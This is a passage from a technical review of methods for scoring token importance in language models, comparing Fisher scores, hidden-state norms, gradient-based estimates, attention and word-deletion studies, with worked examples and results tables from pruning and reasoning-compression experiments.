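The Fisher score measures how strongly the next-word probabilities react to a small change in one token's hidden state. The calculation starts with a matrix $H_s$, which records how much each logit changes per unit change in each entry of token $s$'s hidden state. A second matrix converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. If $p$ is the list of next-word probabilities, this matrix is

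$$F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

It gives no weight to a change that raises every logit equally, because the softmax cancels it, and little weight to any change when the model is almost certain of the next word. Together, the two matrices estimate the effect of a small change $\delta$ in the hidden state:

$$K_s = H_s^\top F H_s, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top K_s\,\delta$$

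where $p'$ is the new prediction. For a final hidden state, apart from the last normalisation step, $K_s$ is the matrix $G$ that Oyama and colleagues used for whitening. The Fisher score is the sum of its diagonal entries, $\kappa_s = \mathrm{tr}(K_s)$.

Suppose a model has to choose between two next words and gives the first a probability of 0.8. With two words, only the gap between their logits matters, and $F$ multiplies the squared change in that gap by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Two of the tokens in the context have two-dimensional hidden states:

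| Token | Hidden state | Norm | Change in gap per unit change in each entry | Fisher score | Fall in probability if zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 20) | 20 | (0.5, 0) | 0.16 × 0.5² = 0.04 | 0 |
| B | (3, 4) | 5 | (1, 0) | 0.16 × 1² = 0.16 | 0.63 |

Vector A is four times as long as vector B, but it lies entirely in a direction that doesn't affect the output. The norm ranks A first, while the Fisher score and the effect of zeroing both rank B first.

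The example also shows a weakness of the Fisher score. A contributes nothing, yet it scores 0.04, because the output would change if A's first entry changed. The score adds up the sensitivity to changes in every direction, regardless of where the vector points. Including the hidden state in the formula, as $\tfrac12 h^\top K_s h$, would give 0 for A and 0.72 for B, but Mudarisov and colleagues did not include this version.

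One experiment tested whether direction matters as much as the theory implies. It added changes of equal length to hidden states, some in output-sensitive directions and some in prediction-null ones. At almost every layer, changes in the sensitive directions altered the prediction by orders of magnitude more, and the difference usually grew towards the output. The number of sensitive directions stayed far below the number of dimensions. Most of a long hidden state's length could therefore lie in directions that hardly affect the prediction, although the experiment did not measure how real hidden states divide between the two.

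The Fisher formula predicted changes in the model's output well when the added changes were of moderate size. It was much worse at predicting the loss on the word that actually came next, for which an ordinary gradient was enough. This is a disadvantage in a pruning test that measures loss on real text. The score is also slow to compute. Mudarisov and colleagues estimate it by multiplying $K_s$ by random vectors of +1s and −1s. Computing their full set of statistics for Llama 2 7B on 32 texts of 512 tokens took about four hours on a GPU, whereas computing norms takes only one forward pass per text.

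### Pruning by norm

In the pruning test, every token stays in the text, but the model skips some of its layers' updates at the lowest-ranked positions. Mudarisov and colleagues skipped 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the updates. On WikiText, the Fisher score and attention both did far better than random choice, and the Fisher score did slightly better than attention in several cases.

The norm appears only in an appendix, which measures the rise in cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) averaged across models. The Fisher score did slightly better there than attention, gradient × activation and two simplified versions of itself. The norm did better than the Fisher score at small drop fractions and worse at the largest, although Mudarisov and colleagues had expected the Fisher score to beat it. They chart this comparison without giving figures for the norm, and do not explain the reversal.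 The norm's advantage at small drop fractions resembles the finding from NormXLogit's tests on Llama 2 that tokens with the smallest input norms could be removed with little effect, although that was a different norm.

A hidden state's norm is an odd basis for choosing which updates a model can skip, because the damage depends on the size and direction of the update, while the norm measures the vector that the update modifies. The longer that vector is, the less the same update turns it and the less it affects later blocks. An update of length 2 at right angles to a vector of length 20 turns it by about 6 degrees. The same update would turn the spike token's vector in Llama 2 7B, which has a norm of 3,044, by 0.04 degrees. Updates at spike tokens should therefore usually be the safest to skip, but a rule that keeps the longest vectors keeps those updates. Pruning the longest vectors first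 would have tested this, but the experiment pruned only the shortest first.

The layer that creates massive activations is an exception. The first token's hidden state still has a small norm when it enters that layer, but the update is enormous. A norm measured at that point wouldn't prevent the update from being skipped, and the Fisher score might not either, because it measures only the effect of small changes. Mudarisov and colleagues chose cross-entropy because rare catastrophic failures can dominate average perplexity. Skipping this update could cause such failures, but they did not investigate the cause.

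### Gradient × hidden state in reasoning text

The Fisher score measures how strongly the output reacts to a change, and the norm measures how large a change it would be to delete the vector. An estimate of the effect of deletion needs both, as well as the direction. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, built such an estimate to shorten chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If $f(h)$ is the log-probability of the correct answer as a function of one token's hidden state at one layer, a straight-line approximation gives

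$$f(h) - f(0) \approx \nabla f(h)\cdot h = \|\nabla f(h)\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the hidden state. The norm is one of three factors. In the two-token example, if the first word is correct, the gradients are (0.1, 0) for A and (0.2, 0) for B, so the scores are 0 and 0.6. The score for A is exactly right. Zeroing B would really lower the log-probability by 1.57, so the straight line gives the right order but underestimates the effect.

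Zhao and colleagues tested the approximation on eight school maths problems from GSM8K, using Qwen2.5 1.5B. They shrank hidden states by varying proportions and found that, among the quarter of token–layer pairs with the largest effects, the median effect was within about 10 per cent of the prediction. They also ranked tokens by the estimate and by the measured effect of zeroing. The two rankings shared 72 per cent of the tokens in their top 30 per cent and 81 per cent of those in their top half, compared with the 30 and 50 per cent expected by chance.

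Normalisation limits what gradient × hidden state can measure. The last layer of a Qwen or Llama model uses earlier tokens' hidden states only after normalising them, so halving one just before that layer doesn't change the prediction at a later position. Gradient × hidden state is therefore zero there, however much the token contributes. In earlier layers it isn't zero, because later blocks add their updates at full size to the halved vector. It then partly measures the effect of changing the size of the token's existing content relative to those updates.

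Zhao and colleagues call the effect of zeroing a token *necessity*. They add a second measure, *sufficiency*, which is how much the answer's probability rises when the token's hidden state is copied into the last position of a prompt that contains no reasoning. On 100 problems from MATH, a set of harder competition questions, the tokens with the highest sufficiency recovered much of the lost probability, while random tokens and controls with matching norms did not, which is direct evidence that the norm alone doesn't produce the effect. The two measures were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation was −0.07, and their top 30 per cent of tokens overlapped by 28 per cent, about as much as two random selections would.

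The final method, MIST, estimates both measures from gradients and combines them. To test it, Zhao and colleagues kept 50 to 90 per cent of the tokens in each chain, fine-tuned the model on the shortened chains and measured its accuracy on new problems. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in per cent, compared with a model fine-tuned on full chains.

| Score used to choose tokens | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Mistral 7B | MATH, Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
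|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | −2.4 | −1.3 | +5.3 | +1.2 |
| TokenSkip (a separate classifier) | −4.3 | −2.1 | −4.1 | −2.3 |
| Norm of the gradient | −11.9 | −9.2 | −6.6 | −3.8 |
| Attention with rollout | −35.1 | −28.8 | −4.2 | −2.6 |
| Attention from the answer (H2O) | −45.2 | −32.6 | −6.7 | −6.6 |
| Self-information | −29.2 | −39.5 | −14.1 | −14.1 |

The fine-tuned models wrote 9 to 21 per cent fewer tokens with MIST. Comparing the first and third rows suggests that a gradient is more useful when multiplied by the hidden state, although MIST also adds sufficiency and combines all the layers. The experiment did not include the hidden-state norm by itself. It is also an indirect test of importance, because a model trained on chains without numbers learns to leave numbers out, whether or not it relied on them before.

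The poor results for attention may come from the way these methods combine heads. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, repeatedly deleted the reasoning token whose loss did the least damage. They then trained a small network to predict the effect of each deletion from the average attention that the token received in each head of Llama 3.1 8B. After training on 200 problems, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real effects on 1,000 new problems. Attention weights thus contain a lot of information about importance that a plain average over heads loses. Norms from all layers could likewise contain information that one layer's norms lack, so training a network on all of them would be a fairer test than ranking tokens by the norms from one layer.

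The tokens MIST keeps also depend on the subject matter. When keeping half of the tokens in GSM8K chains, it retained 75 per cent of the numbers and 66 per cent of the mathematical operators, while attention with rollout retained 22 per cent of the numbers. A norm that tracks informativeness would probably rank a number such as 30 low because it occurs in all kinds of text, even though the answer to a calculation may depend on it more than on any other token.

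### Positive and negative activations

Gradient × hidden state takes account of the sign of each entry, which a norm discards. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Token Reduction for State Space Models*, compared several ways of treating signs in Mamba, a family of language models without attention. These models carry a running state from token to token:

$$h_t = \bar A\,h_{t-1} + \bar B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

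where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $y_t$ the output. As there are no attention weights to rank tokens by, Zhan and colleagues use the average of the positive entries of $y_t$, counting negative entries as zero.

The vector (5, −5, 1) has an L1 norm of 11, a plain sum of 1 and a positive sum of 6. For (2, 2, 1), all three are 5. The plain sum ranks the second vector higher because the large entries of the first cancel, while the other two scores rank the first vector higher. The positive sum is the average of the L1 norm and the plain sum, so it is close to half the L1 norm when a vector's positive and negative entries roughly balance.

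The method uses the ranking to split the tokens into a more important half and a less important half. It then pairs each less important token with the most similar token in the other half, and removes or merges the tokens in the closest pairs. The table shows results for Mamba 2.8B with 20 per cent less computation. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The accuracy is an average over six tasks.

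| Score | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 4.2 | 63.3% |
| Positive entries only | 24.0 | 57.6% |
| L2 norm | 23.9 | 57.5% |
| L1 norm | 23.9 | 56.8% |
| Plain sum | 1,365.7 | 40.7% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that positive entries consistently give better results. The advantage over the L2 norm is only 0.1 points here, and in Mamba-2 2.7B the positive sum beat the L1 norm by the same amount, 58.7 to 58.6. The plain sum scored 58.5 in that model, so it doesn't fail in every model. These results show that letting positive and negative entries cancel can do serious harm, but showing that positive entries matter more than negative ones would require testing a version that uses only the negative entries.

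### Collocation, grammar and repeated words

Scores based on a model's predictions can also show which kinds of words matter. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split the final hidden state of OPT, a text generator with 125 million parameters, into one part per input token plus a remainder. The method resembles DecompX, except that it approximates the feed-forward block's non-linear function by its tangent and assigns the constant part of the tangent to the remainder. If $z$ is the vector of logits and $z_k$ the part that comes from word $k$, that word's importance for the next word $w$ is

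$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}(z)_w - \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}(z - z_k)_w$$

If the probability of the next word falls from 0.4 to 0.1 without word $k$, then word $k$ scores 2.

Oh and Schuler compared this measure with attention weights and gradient norms on two collections of English text and found only weak correlations. Attention weights correlated best in the first layer, before the hidden states had mixed much, and gradient norms correlated somewhat better than attention weights. However, gradient norms approach zero whenever the model is confident and correct, so they make every context word look unimportant for an easy prediction.

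Oh and Schuler then took the highest-scoring context word for each of 162,882 predicted words and used regression to look for properties that explained its score. One property was pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than chance would predict. If *groom* makes up one in 100,000 words overall but one in 500 of the words that follow *wedding*, their PMI is $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6. The table lists the properties in order of how much they improved the regression, from most to least.

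| Relation between the two words | Standardised coefficient | Improvement in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| PMI as neighbours | 1.22 | 6,151 |
| PMI within a document | 1.29 | 3,195 |
| Direct grammatical dependency | 1.06 | 1,982 |
| Reference to the same person or thing | 0.12 | 26 |

Collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together, was the strongest influence. The last column somewhat overstates its lead, because the regression attributes any overlap between properties to the ones added first. In the final model, the coefficient for grammar is almost as large as the two for collocation.

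PMI connects these results with the word2vec studies, because a word's information gain is the average of its PMI with the words around it. A norm that tracks information gain reflects how strongly a word predicts its neighbours on average, whereas $\Delta$LP depends on how strongly it predicts one particular word. *Wedding* should have a fairly long vector because it has distinctive neighbours. It matters a great deal when the next word is *groom*, but probably contributes little when the next word is *was*, even though its vector is just as long.

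Oh and Schuler also tested how often the highest-scoring context words had a grammatical link to the predicted word. The figures were 83 per cent for adjectives that modify a noun and 80 per cent for parts of compounds, against 36 and 40 per cent for random words earlier in the sentence. For determiners such as *the*, it was 52 per cent, against 37 by chance. Determiners have short vectors in word2vec, so their lower figure is consistent with the norms. But they were still often among the highest-scoring words for the nouns that followed them. Some of this may reflect distance, since determiners are usually close to their nouns and the random words could come from anywhere earlier in the sentence.

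Repetition affects how much a context word matters to a prediction, which no fixed norm can capture. When the model predicted a mention of something already in the text, the context word with the highest score belonged to an earlier mention 61 per cent of the time for singular proper nouns. For personal pronouns the rate was only 27 per cent, lower than the 37 per cent that would have come from always choosing the most recent pronoun. The rate for proper nouns was high largely because writers repeat them word for word, so the first *Canada* helps the model predict the second.

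### Parts of speech in different contexts

Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, measured how much each word contributes to the meaning of a sentence. They trained one model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as in MNLI, and a second to recognise paraphrases. For each model, they trained a further network to mask as many words as possible without changing the model's decision. A word's score is the probability that the masking network leaves it unmasked.

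Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs scored high with both models, while determiners, prepositions and conjunctions scored low. Schakel and Wilson found a similar pattern of norms in physics abstracts, except that verbs there overlapped with function words. Pronouns are a clearer exception, because they had short vectors in the physics abstracts but were among the highest-scoring classes here. Pronouns occur in all kinds of contexts, so they provide little information about the words around them, yet replacing *she* with *they* can change whether one sentence follows from another.

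The scores also varied a lot for the same word, unlike the norm of a static vector. Javorský and colleagues compared the lowest and highest scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of each word that occurred at least 100 times in the training data. The difference was often around 0.5 in the paraphrase model and closer to 1 in the inference model, where one or two words can make two sentences contradict each other.

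To test whether the scores were specific to one task, the study used the inference model's scores to remove words from the paraphrase model's input. Removing the lowest-ranked 30 per cent of words from both sentences reduced accuracy from 85.1 to 82.6 per cent, while random removal reduced it to about 70 per cent. The advantage over random removal was largest, at 18 points, when half of the words were removed. The study did not compare its scores with other measures of word importance, so it is unclear how much of this advantage word frequency or a norm could match.

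Scores also varied with a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the inference model, the main word of a sentence, usually its verb, scored 0.52 on average, words that depend directly on it scored 0.36, and words one level further down scored 0.23. The rank correlation between score and depth was only −0.31, but it suggests that the scores partly reflect a word's position in its sentence. A fixed norm can't reflect this, because the same noun may be near the top of one sentence's tree and deep in another's.

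### Deleting function words

An older experiment strongly supported the idea that models rely mostly on content words. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and that transformers have largely replaced in language modelling. They deleted either all content words or all function words from the context, except for the last few tokens before the predicted word. As a control, they deleted the same number of words at random.

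Deleting content words from all but the last five tokens of an LSTM's context raised perplexity by about 65 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for random deletion. Deleting function words raised it by about 15 per cent, much the same as random deletion. Beyond the last 20 tokens, only deleting content words had a sizeable effect. These results agree well with word2vec norms. But the LSTM used only about 200 tokens of context and ignored word order beyond the last 50, so distant text served as little more than a list of topics.

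Transformers seem to depend more on function words. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) removed articles, other very common words and punctuation from the input of large language models, in tasks that required specialist knowledge or a long context. Performance fell consistently, even when the removals were limited to tokens that GPT-4o judged unnecessary to the meaning. The paper suggests that models store information about the context at such tokens. This is consistent with *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, which found topic information in the later hidden states of function words.

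Deleting a word also removes its position, which may explain another part of the damage. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) tested small language models on BLiMP with function words either deleted or left in place with all attention to and from them blocked. Deletion lowered accuracy more overall, so a function word can help a model by occupying a position. A norm doesn't measure this effect, and a removal test that deletes words combines the effect of losing a word with the effect of moving its neighbours closer together.

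Function words also differ in how much their removal matters. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing every *the* from a prompt had almost no effect on question answering, while removing *a* made the answers worse. Removing a given word also did more harm in long texts than in short ones. Both articles are extremely common and carry little information about the words around them, so neither frequency nor informativeness would predict this difference. The paper speculates that models use some uninformative words as temporary storage, and compares them to tokens in image models that represent empty background but have unusually large norms. Large norms do occur at *and* and *of* in Mixtral 8x7B, but the paper did not measure norms at *a*, so the comparison is untested.
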